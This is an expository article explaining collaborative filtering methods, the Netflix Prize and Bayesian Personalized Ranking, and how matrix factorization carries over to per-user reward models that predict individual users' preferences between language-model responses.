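# Lessons from collaborative filtering for personalized reward modeling

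## Rating matrices, user embeddings and per-user reward models

Collaborative filtering methods predict what one person will like from the recorded preferences of many people. Online shops and streaming services use them to choose which products, films and songs to show each customer. The best-known method, matrix factorization, represents each customer and each product as a short list of numbers. Since 2024, researchers have adapted it to predict which of several answers from a large language model a particular user would prefer.

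The term "collaborative filtering" is older than automatic rating prediction. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) described an experimental mail system at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in which readers attached comments to messages and others filtered their mail by those comments. A Tapestry user could ask for every posting to which Smith, Jones or O'Brien had replied, but had to know beforehand that those three had good judgment. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) automated the choice of whose judgment to use. Readers of Usenet, a network of discussion boards, rated articles from 1 to 5, and a server worked out whose ratings to use for each reader, assuming that people who have agreed before will tend to agree again.

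GroupLens made its predictions without using the content of the articles. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) contrast this approach with content filtering, which uses descriptions of the items. For example, trained analysts scored songs on hundreds of musical characteristics for the internet radio service Pandora. Collaborative filtering needs no such descriptions, so the same program can handle songs, films or news. However, it has a cold-start problem because ratings provide no information about an item that nobody has rated or a person who has rated nothing.

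### Two ways to fill in a missing rating

Take four people and five films, with invented ratings from 1 to 5 stars. Ana has not seen the action comedy.

| | Heist thriller | Family drama | Slapstick comedy | Courtroom tragedy | Action comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Cleo | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

A neighbor method looks for people whose ratings rise and fall with Ana's. Resnick and colleagues measured this with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite tastes to 1 for matching ones, computed only over items that both people had rated. Ana's correlation is about 0.71 with Ben, 0 with Dev and −1 with Cleo. The method then takes the difference between each person's rating of the action comedy and their average on the other four films, and averages these differences, weighted by the correlations.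 Ben rated the film 2 stars above his average, which raises Ana's predicted rating. Cleo rated it 2 stars below hers, which also raises the prediction because her correlation with Ana is negative. Dev's rating has no effect because his correlation is 0. The weighted average is 2 stars, which is added to Ana's own average of 3 to predict a rating of 5.

Matrix factorization fills in the same cell without comparing people directly. It assigns each film two numbers: (1, 0) for the thriller, (−1, 0) for the family drama, (0, 1) for the slapstick, (0, −1) for the tragedy and (1, 1) for the action comedy. It also assigns two numbers to each person: Ana (1, 1), Ben (2, 0), Cleo (−1, −1) and Dev (1, −1). The predicted rating is the overall average rating of 3, plus the product of the person's and film's first numbers, plus the product of their second numbers. This reproduces all 19 ratings in the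 table and gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 for Ana and the action comedy.

The list of numbers for a person is a user embedding, the list for a film is an item embedding, and the length of the lists, here two, is the rank. Koren and colleagues describe 20 to 100 numbers as typical. The numbers are fitted only so that their products match the recorded ratings, so calling the first number in the example "suspense" and the second "humor" would be a reader's interpretation. Many sets of numbers match the ratings equally well. For example, doubling every film's numbers and halving every person's changes no prediction.

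Much of the variation in real ratings has nothing to do with individual taste, because some films are widely liked and some people are hard to please. Koren and colleagues therefore add an offset for each film and each user. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a critical viewer named Joe rates films 0.3 below average, so the estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 before accounting for his particular tastes. The embeddings have to explain only the remaining variation, but they must do so from sparse data, since a real viewer rates a small fraction of the catalogue.

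### Reward models and what pooling does to disagreement

Developers of language models also need to predict human judgments. They commonly improve a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer the annotators chose. Since annotators cannot read every answer produced in training, a reward model scores answers in their place. It takes a prompt (the user's request) and a response, and returns one number, higher for a better response. In the usual design, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a language model processes the prompt and response, and one added layer turns its internal representation at the end of the text into the score. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several drafts or as the signal for further training.

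The annotators supply choices and no scores. To get from one to the other, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the difference between two scores fixes the probability of a choice. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives response A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of log(1 + exp(−d)) over all pairs, where d is the chosen response's score minus the other's. A pair adds 0.13 to this sum when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

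Developers normally pool everyone's comparisons and discard the annotators' identities. The resulting pooled reward model gives a response the same score no matter who is asking. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. The assumption does little harm where people largely agree.

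When annotators disagree, the pooled model fails predictably. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a case in which one user prefers a formal answer, another prefers a casual one, and the pooled model scores the two answers about equally, satisfying neither user. If a share s of annotators choose the formal answer, the best-fitting difference d in the formula is log(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 for an even split. If 80% choose the formal answer, d is 1.39, and the model favors that answer for everyone, including the 20% of users who would reject it. More data cannot raise the model's accuracy on that pair above 80%.

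Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", information that affects the choice but is not given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students badly. Comparisons do not measure the size of that harm. If 80% of students would gain 1 unit of benefit from the other content and 20% would gain 10 units from the grant information, the grant information would provide more benefit on average (2 units against 0.8), but 80% of students would still choose the other content.

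The example illustrates a theorem that Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. If annotators could report their benefit as a number, ordinary least-squares regression on those numbers would recover the average benefit instead. Halpern and colleagues add that Borda's rule tends to favor broadly acceptable responses, so a bland response can outrank a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike.

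However, real reward models do not always give near-equal scores to responses that annotators disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated the two responses in such pairs by about as much as in pairs with high agreement, even when trained on every annotator's label. A reward model generalizes from other pairs, so an even split among annotators on one pair need not produce a tie. Users in a minority may thus get a compromise that suits nobody, or a model that scores the response they would have rejected well above the one they prefer.

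### A separate score for each user

A per-user reward model scores a response based on the user as well as the prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) defines it as a reward function conditioned on user-specific information, and notes that explicit descriptions of people's preferences are often unavailable. The information then has to come from a person's earlier choices, and there may be very few of them. One test set in *CoPL* (2025) allows eight comparisons per user. This is far too few to train a whole reward model from scratch, but collaborative filtering was invented for situations where each user provides little data.

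Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, make the link explicit. They start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where every cell holds the score that this user would give to this item. If the table has low rank, each row is a weighted mixture of a few shared rows. Carried over to text, the shared rows become basis reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, and the score for user u is

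r(u, x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + …,

where y is the response and the weights w₁, w₂, … belong to user u. These weights are the user embedding.

Suppose that R₁ measures accuracy and R₂ formality, and that a formal answer scores 2 on R₁ and 1 on R₂, while a casual answer scores 2 and −1. Ana's weights are (1, 1), so she scores the formal answer 3 and the casual one 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives her an 88% chance of choosing the formal answer. Ben's weights are (1, −1), so his scores are reversed and his chance of choosing it is 12%. Averaging their weights gives (1, 0), under which both answers score 2, so the averaged weights don't capture either user's preference for one answer over the other.

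*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) writes every user's weights as a sum of this kind, with a part common to the population, which is (1, 0) in the example, and a personal deviation, which is (0, 1) for Ana and (0, −1) for Ben. Setting all deviations to zero leaves one reward model for everybody, and comparing its accuracy with the full model's measures how much the personal part contributes.

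### How far the correspondence goes

The two fields are similar enough that *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) applies one framework to both. A labeler, a prompt and two responses take the places of a user, a context and two products. For film ratings, the terms correspond as follows.

| Film recommendation | Per-user reward modeling |
|---|---|
| User | Annotator, or user of the chatbot |
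| Film | A prompt together with one response |
| Star rating | Choice between two responses to the same prompt |
| User embedding | The user's weights on the basis reward functions |
| Item embedding | The values of the basis reward functions for that prompt and response |
| Catalogue of films | All texts that a model could write |

The catalogue is the harder of these to carry over. Films stay on a list for years and gather ratings, whereas a language model writes each response anew. Bose and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of V tokens (words or pieces of words) allows Vᴷ potential items of K tokens. That comes to about 10⁴⁵ for a ten-token reply from a vocabulary of 32,000. Two people will hardly ever have judged the same response unless an experimenter arranged it, and without such overlap a neighbor method has no shared ratings from which to compute correlations. Each new response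 is like a Usenet article that nobody has read, for which GroupLens could make no prediction.

Per-user reward models avoid this problem by computing the item embedding from the text itself. In the older terminology, they are hybrids that use content filtering for items and collaborative filtering for users. They therefore depend on how well the computation extends to new material. Halpern and colleagues point out that a preference model has to generalize from judged responses to unseen ones, from the collected prompts to other prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population.

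Comparisons leave out information that star ratings contain. Subtracting Joe's predicted rating of one film from his predicted rating of another cancels the overall average and his habit of rating low. What remains is the difference between the two films' offsets, plus Joe's embedding multiplied by the difference between the two item embeddings. This usefully makes harsh and generous judges look alike, but it also removes any sign of whether Joe liked either film. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels as well, so the comparisons by themselves set no common scale across prompts. Strength of preference is usually lost too. Even where annotators grade how much better one response is, the most common practice, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to keep only which one they chose. The difference from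 film ratings is one of degree, though, because viewers also rate films relative to others they have rated recently, as Koren and colleagues mention.

Evidence on which lessons survive these changes comes from several kinds of work. Contests in predicting film ratings, above all the Netflix Prize, tested the methods on real customers' data, but only with star ratings and a fixed catalogue. Theory gives the number of comparisons that suffice if tastes have low rank. Experiments with simulated users test whether a method can recover planted differences, and comparisons made by real people show whether such differences exist outside simulation. Published results from real comparisons need careful reading. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from the personal terms on PRISM and Community Alignment, two large collections of such comparisons, and they report that a bug in data preparation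 affected the accuracies published for LoRe. Experiments on new users measure how much a few choices can improve predictions for someone absent from training. Only observation of deployed recommenders shows what happens once a system's recommendations begin to shape the data it learns from.

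## The Netflix Prize and what predicting film ratings taught

On October 2, 2006, Netflix, then an online DVD rental company, offered one million dollars to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. More than 50,000 people took part over almost three years. The contest worked as a large experiment in collaborative filtering because all the teams had the same data and Netflix scored their entries against the same hidden ratings.

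*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) describes the Netflix Prize data. Netflix published 100,480,507 dated ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. Only 1.2% of the possible customer-film pairs had a rating, and the ratings were spread unevenly. The average customer had rated 209 films, but many had rated fewer than five, and five had rated more than 10,000. Almost half of the customers had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while the least-rated film had three ratings.

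Contestants had to predict another 2,817,131 ratings, which Netflix kept secret. A public leaderboard showed each team's error on half of them, the quiz set. Netflix used the other half, the test set, to award the prizes. It did not reveal which ratings belonged to which half, so nobody could tune a model to the ratings that would decide the winner. Netflix also marked about 1.4 million of the published ratings as a probe set, statistically similar to the secret ratings, so that teams could test their own models. The secret ratings were recent, and a larger share of them than of the published ratings came from customers who rarely rated anything. Koren and Bell note in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* that these customers' ratings are harder to predict, but that a real recommender has to serve them too.

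The Netflix Prize measured error by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars. Three predictions that miss by 0, 1 and 2 stars have an average miss of 1 star but an RMSE of 1.29, because squaring gives large misses more weight.

Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the test set, which put the target at 0.8572. On July 26, 2009, the team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted predictions with an RMSE of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. Another team, The Ensemble, matched that score twenty minutes later, and the earlier entry won.

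There is little sign that the top teams climbed the leaderboard by overfitting the quiz set, though the large number of submissions made this possible. The winners' error was 0.0013 higher on the test set than on the quiz set, and the gap was 0.0011 for Cinematch, which was not competing.

### What the offsets explain

The simplest model predicts the overall average, about 3.6 stars, for every customer and film. According to Feuerverger and colleagues, its RMSE on the probe set is 1.1296. Predicting each customer's average gives 1.0688, and predicting each film's average gives 1.0528. A model with both a customer offset and a film offset reaches 0.9841.

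If each offset is simply the difference between a customer's or film's average rating and the overall average, the error is 0.9945. Someone who watches only excellent films then looks like a generous rater, and the model counts the quality of the films twice. Estimating all the offsets together avoids this.

The table gives the errors of the main steps on the quiz set.

| Model | RMSE on the quiz set |
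|---|---|
| Average rating of each film | 1.0540 |
| User and film offsets | 0.9799 |
| Offsets that change over time | 0.9555 |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 |
| Offsets and vectors of rank 200 | 0.9009 |
| The same, plus which films each user rated | 0.8911 |
| The same, plus changes over time | 0.8799 |
| Blend that won the 2007 Progress Prize | 0.8712 |
| Blend that won the 2008 Progress Prize | 0.8616 |
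| Winning blend of 2009 | 0.8554 |

The steps are easier to compare by mean squared error, which is about 1.28 for predicting the overall average and 0.73 for the winning blend. The offsets alone lower it from 1.28 to 0.96, which is 58% of the total reduction. The vectors account for another 27%, and everything else for about 15%. These shares are approximate because the 1.28 figure comes from the probe set and the others from the quiz set.

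Most of what the best models could predict did not depend on individual taste. A user offset raises or lowers all of a person's predicted ratings equally, so it cannot change which film ranks highest. Film offsets rank the films in the same order for everyone. Koren and Bell point out that offsets alone cannot produce personalized recommendations, yet offsets adjusted for time came within 0.0041 RMSE of Cinematch.

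For per-user reward models, the relevant step in the table is the drop in RMSE from 0.9799 to 0.9009. When someone chooses between two responses, the user offset cancels, and the item offset serves as a pooled reward model's score. Personalization then comes only from the vectors, which reduced the RMSE by 8% in the contest.

### Fitting the vectors

Koren and colleagues write the predicted rating of film i by user u as

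r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ·qᵢ,

where μ is the overall average, bᵤ and bᵢ are the two offsets, and pᵤ·qᵢ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the user embedding pᵤ and the item embedding qᵢ.

Mathematicians had long had a method, singular value decomposition, for finding the vectors that best approximate a complete table. It is undefined when entries are missing. Earlier recommender systems filled the gaps with guesses first, but in the Netflix table that would have meant adding more than 80 invented ratings for every real one. The contestants fitted their vectors to the known ratings only, by minimizing

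Σ (rᵤᵢ − μ − bᵤ − bᵢ − pᵤ·qᵢ)² + λ(Σ‖pᵤ‖² + Σ‖qᵢ‖² + Σbᵤ² + Σbᵢ²).

The first sum runs over the known ratings. The rest is the penalty, where ‖pᵤ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of pᵤ. The penalty keeps the entries small unless larger values improve the fit by more than they increase the penalty. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength, and contestants chose it by trying several values and checking the predictions on held-out ratings. At rank 200, the vectors for all users and films contain about 100 million numbers, roughly one for each published rating, so without a penalty the model could reproduce the training ratings closely and still predict new ones badly.

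Brandyn Webb, who competed under the name Simon Funk, made this approach popular. Less than a month into the contest, he jumped to fourth place, 3.88% ahead of Cinematch, according to a *New York Times* article that Healy (2008) quotes in *Netflix Weirdness*. He explained his method in a December 2006 blog post. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh describe his program as short and simple. One of his early submissions reached 0.8914 on the quiz set.

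Funk's method is called stochastic gradient descent. The program takes one rating at a time, computes the error e = rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ, and adjusts the numbers that produced the prediction. If each rating carries its own share of the penalty, it contributes e² + λ(‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖²) to the total, leaving the offsets aside. The derivative with respect to pᵤ is −2eqᵢ + 2λpᵤ. Moving a small distance in the opposite direction, and doing the same for the film, gives the updates

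pᵤ ← pᵤ + γ(e qᵢ − λpᵤ) and qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ(e pᵤ − λqᵢ),

where γ is the step size, which absorbs the factor of 2. Both updates use the old values.

In the example of Joe and *Titanic*, the offsets predict 3.9 stars. Suppose the rank is 1, Joe's number is 0.2 and the film's is 0.5. The full prediction is 3.9 + 0.1 = 4.0. Joe gives the film 5 stars, so e = 1. With γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, Joe's number rises to 0.25 and the film's to 0.52, which raises the prediction to 4.03 even if the offsets don't change. Joe's new number also changes his predicted ratings for other films, and the film's new number changes other people's predicted ratings for *Titanic*. The program makes many passes over all the ratings, repeating these adjustments. On a desktop computer, Feuerverger and colleagues needed about 3 seconds for each pass and four to six hours for a model of rank 40.

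Funk fitted one entry of the vectors at a time. As he explained to Piatetsky-Shapiro in *Interview with Simon Funk* (2007), multiplying a single column of numbers by a single row gives a full table. His program looked for the column and row whose table came closest to the real ratings, then looked for another column and row to fit the remaining error.

Alternating least squares minimizes the same kind of penalized error in larger steps. If the film vectors stay fixed, finding the best vector for a user is an ordinary regression problem with an exact solution. At rank 1 the solution is

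pᵤ = Σ qᵢdᵤᵢ / (Σ qᵢ² + λ),

where dᵤᵢ is the rating minus the prediction from the offsets, and both sums run over the films that the user has rated. After solving for every user, the program fixes the user vectors and solves for every film, and so on. No step can increase the penalized error, and a few dozen rounds are usually enough. Koren and colleagues consider gradient steps easier and faster in general. They prefer alternating least squares when many processors can share the work, since each user's solution is independent of the others', or when every cell of the table counts as data.

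Neither procedure is sure to find the best vectors, because the problem has several local minima. Feuerverger and colleagues found that different random starting points seldom led to poor results. Averaging the predictions from several starts could beat a single model of higher rank.

The vectors, learned entirely from ratings, often made sense to people who knew the films. In a model fit by Koren and colleagues, the first number in each film's vector separated lowbrow comedies and horror films, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, from serious dramas with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The second ranged from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones.

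Contestants could use outside databases about the films, and some tried, but none of the top teams ended up using any. Such information didn't reduce the error, with the possible exception of more exact release dates. Feuerverger and colleagues suggest that the ratings, which averaged more than 5,600 per film, were numerous enough to stand in for it. A newly written response from a language model has no ratings, so this finding gives no reason to ignore its text.

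### Users with few ratings

The rank-1 formula above also explains what the penalty does for people who have rated little. Suppose that every film has the value 1 and that a user rates every film one star above the prediction from the offsets. Then both qᵢ and dᵤᵢ equal 1 for each of the n films rated, and the formula becomes

pᵤ = n / (n + λ).

With a penalty of 5, the estimate is 0.17 after one rating, 0.50 after five, 0.80 after twenty and 0.98 after 209, the average number per user in the contest. The user is equally enthusiastic throughout, but a single high rating could be due to a good evening or an unusually good film. After one rating, the model therefore predicts that the next will be only 0.17 stars above the offsets instead of a full star. Statisticians call this pull toward zero shrinkage.

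The penalty can also be read as a prior, an assumption about users before any of their ratings come in. Assume that the values of pᵤ follow a bell curve around 0 with variance τ², and that a person's ratings scatter around their taste with variance σ². Given the ratings, the probability of a particular pᵤ is proportional to

exp(−Σ(dᵤᵢ − pᵤ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−pᵤ² / 2τ²).

The most probable pᵤ minimizes Σ(dᵤᵢ − pᵤ)² + (σ²/τ²)pᵤ². This is the penalized squared error from before, with λ = σ²/τ². A penalty of 5 therefore amounts to assuming that the variance of single ratings around a person's taste is five times the variance of tastes between people. If tastes differed more between people, or each person rated more consistently, the right penalty would be smaller.

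Feuerverger and colleagues applied this reasoning to the offsets. The variance was 0.23 between customers' average ratings and 0.28 between films' averages, and the remaining error had a variance slightly below 1. Dividing the error variance by each of the other two gives a penalty of about 4 for both, but Koren and Bell used 10 for users and 25 for films. Feuerverger and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch between the training data and the ratings to be predicted, which calls for more caution than the theory provides. Mnih and Salakhutdinov built the whole model in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (2007) on priors of this kind and extended it so that the strength of the priors adapted to the data. One of their aims was to handle users with very few ratings.

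Some contestants applied the penalty once per rating instead of once per user. In the example, this means minimizing n(1 − pᵤ)² + nλpᵤ², which gives pᵤ = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 5, pᵤ is 0.17 whether the user has rated one film or twenty. Feuerverger and colleagues argue that penalizing each rating is not optimal. Interpreted as a prior, the penalty implies that people who rate more films have tastes closer to the average, and there is no reason in the data to assume that.

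Funk's updates belong to this variant because they subtract λpᵤ at every rating. They still worked well in the contest, and one likely reason is that training stops after a limited number of passes. If the number in the example starts at 0, thirty passes with a step size of 0.005 and λ = 0.02 bring it to 0.14 for a user with one rating and to 0.93 for a user with twenty. The user with one rating gets only thirty updates, so the estimate stays close to its default, much as it would under a fixed penalty.

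### Which films people rated, and when

The published data also revealed which films each customer had chosen to rate. Koren and Bell treat this as implicit feedback, information about taste that comes from what people do and not from the scores they give. A customer who has rated nine war films probably likes war films, whatever the stars. Their model SVD++ gives each film j a second vector, yⱼ, and replaces the user embedding with

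pᵤ + (1/√n) Σ yⱼ,

where the sum runs over the n films that the user rated. This is most useful for people with few ratings. After a single rating, the penalty keeps pᵤ close to zero, but the model has learned the rated film's yⱼ from everyone else who rated it. At rank 200, the addition lowered the error from 0.9009 to 0.8911.

All the leading contestants reported that implicit feedback made a vital difference. However, part of the benefit came from information that was available in the contest but would not be available to a working recommender. To tell the teams what to predict, Netflix had to list the customers and films behind the secret ratings, and the list showed which films those customers would go on to rate.

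Time mattered more than expected for a dataset that looks static. Customers' average rating rose markedly from the beginning of 2004, for reasons that nobody outside Netflix knew. Koren and Bell first let each film's offset vary over 30 periods of about ten weeks, which lowered the error only from 0.9799 to 0.9771. Also letting each user's offset drift steadily over the years lowered it to 0.9731.

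The largest gain came from a separate offset for each user on each day, which reduced the error to 0.9605. A person's ratings on one day tend to cluster around a single value. Koren and Bell suggest that this may reflect the person's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or someone else in the household using the account. Allowing for changes in how widely each user spreads their ratings reduced the error further, to 0.9555.

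A daily offset keeps one day's unusual ratings from distorting the estimate of a person's lasting taste. If someone gave unusually high ratings one evening, the offset for that day accounts for the increase. The offset doesn't help predict ratings on future days, where the model sets it to zero.

Koren and Bell then let the user embeddings change over time as well. With both changes, SVD++ had an error of 0.8891 at rank 20, lower than the 0.8911 it had without them at rank 200. When people compare two texts in one sitting, the effect of a generous mood cancels out like any other user offset. Changes in taste would not cancel out, and Koren and Bell found those the hardest to capture because they are spread over many entries of the user embedding.

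### Blending

The winning entries blended predictions from many models. The 2007 winner combined 107 sets of predictions, and the final winner combined at least 800. Blending works when models make different mistakes. If two models have the same mean squared error and the correlation between their errors is 0.9, averaging their predictions reduces the squared error by 5% and the RMSE by about 2.5%. The winning blend's error was 2.8% lower than that of Koren and Bell's best single model.

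Neighbor methods and matrix factorization worked well together. Factorization captures broad patterns across all films, while a neighbor method can pick up a link between two particular films that factorization misses. Feuerverger and colleagues list an error of 0.9174 for an early neighbor method, 0.9167 for an early factorization, and 0.9071 for the two combined with some corrections for general effects. A contestant's web page titled *Netflix Prize* shows a smaller gain, from 0.9084 for the best variant of factorization to 0.9035 for a blend of two methods.

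Teams began to merge for the same reason. In *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, Bell (2009) recalls that the teams in fifth and sixth place merged and jumped to second. In *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Engineering & Science, 2010), a Caltech graduate describes working alone for most of a year and ending up on a team spanning 11 countries that was in first place with a day to go.

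The contest scored only accuracy and had no penalty for running 800 models, so it rewarded complexity. Feuerverger and colleagues note that a few well-chosen methods usually give good predictions. They also think a 10% improvement was close to the best these data allowed, because people don't rate consistently. Averaging the predictions of the two top teams lowered the test error only from 0.8567 to 0.8555.

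### Ratings that nobody gave

Every rating in the hidden test was one that a customer had chosen to give. The contest therefore did not measure accuracy on the other 98.8% of the table, the part from which a recommender has to choose films. Someone who dislikes horror films and never watches them leaves no horror ratings. A model could predict that this person would give every horror film 4 stars without hurting its contest score, but it would be a poor guide to what they should watch. If researchers assign the texts that people compare, they remove this kind of selection, but they also lose the implicit feedback in people's choices of what to rate.

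The Netflix Prize judged entries by the RMSE of their predicted ratings and didn't test recommendations on users. RMSE counts an error on a film that nobody would recommend as heavily as an error of the same size on a likely favorite. Even so, Koren and Bell cite evidence that small reductions in RMSE can noticeably improve the selection of the few films at the top of a recommendation list.

The secret ratings came later than the published ones but from the same customers, so the contest also did not test predictions for people about whom the models knew nothing. Netflix planned a second contest that would have come closer to this problem. Contestants would have had to predict which films customers would like from the customers' ages, genders, postcodes and past film choices, without their ratings. Netflix canceled it over privacy concerns, after researchers showed that the supposedly anonymous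 ratings from the first contest could be used to identify some of the people who gave them.

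## Theory of learning many people's tastes from pairwise comparisons

The same user and item embeddings can predict ratings or choices, but choices contain less information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that user u picks film i over film j depends on the difference between their predicted ratings, which in the Netflix Prize model is

r̂ᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤⱼ = (bᵢ − bⱼ) + pᵤ·(qᵢ − qⱼ).

The overall average and the user offset have canceled, and only the last term depends on the user.

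Suppose Eva rates two films 5 and 4, and Finn rates them 2 and 1. Eva liked both films and Finn liked neither, but both prefer the first. If the ratings are their true scores, the two films differ by 1 for each person, and each would pick the first film 73% of the time. If Finn also rates every other film 3 stars lower than Eva does, we could not tell the two people apart from any number of comparisons.

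*Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Lu and Negahban, 2014) therefore requires each user's scores to add up to zero. Eva and Finn then both have scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for the two films. Without such a rule, many tables would fit even unlimited data equally well, because adding a constant to all of one user's scores doesn't change the differences between them.

Comparing responses to a single prompt cancels more of the score. We can write the score as a(u, x) + s(u, x, y), where a depends on the user u and the prompt x but not on the response y. Someone who finds tax questions dull may dislike every answer to them. That dislike is part of a(u, x), and it cancels when they compare two answers to the same tax question. A reward model trained on such comparisons may give a poem a score of 3 and a tax answer a 1, but the comparisons provide no evidence that the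 user likes the poem more.

A single choice also hides the size of a difference. Someone who rates the two films 5 and 1 makes the same choice as Eva. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size affects how often people choose the lower-scoring film, since a lead of 4 gives the first film a 98% chance of being chosen, compared with 73% for a lead of 1. Large differences are hard to measure this way because leads of 6 and 8 give chances of 99.8% and 99.97%, which take thousands of choices to distinguish. Lu and Negahban compare the problem to estimating how often a coin lands heads when it almost always does.

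Losing the size of differences may do little harm in practice. In *Preference Completion*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) converted 100,000 film ratings by 943 people into choices, leaving out ties. A method that used the size of each rating difference predicted held-out choices no better than their own method, which used only the order of the two ratings.

### Bayesian Personalized Ranking

Recommender researchers were training models on pairs long before anyone built per-user reward models for text. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) introduced Bayesian Personalized Ranking for shops and video sites that record purchases or views but no ratings. A purchase suggests that the customer wanted the product, but the lack of one may mean that the customer disliked it or never came across it.

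The usual approach was to fit a model to a full table of customers and products, with 1 for every purchase and 0 everywhere else. But the products a shop might recommend to a customer are the ones marked 0. Without regularization, a model flexible enough to fit the table exactly would predict 0 for all of them and could not rank them.

Bayesian Personalized Ranking uses triples (u, i, j) instead, in which user u bought product i but not product j, and assumes that u prefers i. With scores xᵤᵢ = pᵤ·qᵢ, it minimizes

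Σ log(1 + exp(−(xᵤᵢ − xᵤⱼ))) + λ(Σ‖pᵤ‖² + Σ‖qᵢ‖²).

The first sum is the training loss of a Bradley-Terry reward model, except that the scores depend on the user. If the item embedding is computed from a prompt and response, the sum becomes the loss of a per-user reward model. The penalty comes from a Gaussian prior centered on zero, as in matrix factorization for ratings.

Training takes one triple at a time. Let s = 1 / (1 + exp(xᵤᵢ − xᵤⱼ)), the probability that the model gave to the opposite preference. The updates are

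pᵤ ← pᵤ + γ(s(qᵢ − qⱼ) − λpᵤ), qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ(s pᵤ − λqᵢ) and qⱼ ← qⱼ − γ(s pᵤ + λqⱼ).

These resemble Funk's updates for ratings, with s in place of the rating error. If the model gave the recorded preference an 88% chance, s is 0.12, but at a 12% chance s is 0.88, so the more surprising preference moves the vectors about seven times as far. The paper prints the penalty term with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since that would make the vectors grow. The program picks triples at random because each purchase appears in thousands of them, and working through these in order would update the same vectors repeatedly.

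These triples are inferred from behavior such as purchases, not from actual choices between two items. One of the two datasets in *BPR* contains 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers of an online shop with 4,000 products, which yields up to 1.7 billion triples. A customer who bought one shampoo may never have noticed another that a triple ranks below it. An annotator who compares two responses has read both, so the choice reflects a judgment about each. Annotators can also say which of two good responses is better, whereas Bayesian Personalized Ranking includes no comparisons between two products that the same customer bought.

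Rendle and colleagues tested the method by hiding one purchase or rating per user and measuring how often the model scored that item above items the user had never chosen. On a sample of Netflix data with the star ratings removed, ranking films by popularity ordered 87.9% of these pairs correctly. They calculated that no single ranking for everyone could get more than about 88.0% right, and even a simple neighbor method exceeded that limit. Matrix factorization with vectors of 8 numbers, trained on triples, was about as accurate as the same model with vectors of 128 numbers, trained on squared errors.

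### How many comparisons are enough

With N users and M items, there are NM scores to learn. If the table of scores has rank r, only about r(N + M) numbers determine it, r for each user and r for each item. Lu and Negahban, as well as Park and colleagues, proved that this many comparisons, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to learn the table.

Finding the best-fitting table of a given rank is computationally intractable, so both papers limit the nuclear norm instead. Any table is a sum of layers, each the product of one column and one row of numbers, like the layers Funk fitted one at a time. Singular value decomposition finds layers that don't duplicate each other and gives each a size, its singular value. The rank is the number of these layers, and the nuclear norm is the sum of their sizes. Limiting this sum favors tables with few layers, and a program solving the resulting problem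 can't get stuck in a false minimum because there are none.

The nuclear norm is closely related to the penalty from the Netflix Prize. It equals the smallest value of ½(Σ‖pᵤ‖² + Σ‖qᵢ‖²) among all user and item embeddings that produce the table. Penalizing each vector's squared length once therefore penalizes the nuclear norm.

Both results assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true table has at least approximately low rank, and that the comparisons are a random sample of users and pairs. Park and colleagues allow somewhat uneven sampling, as long as no user-item combination appears more than κ times as often as it would under even sampling.

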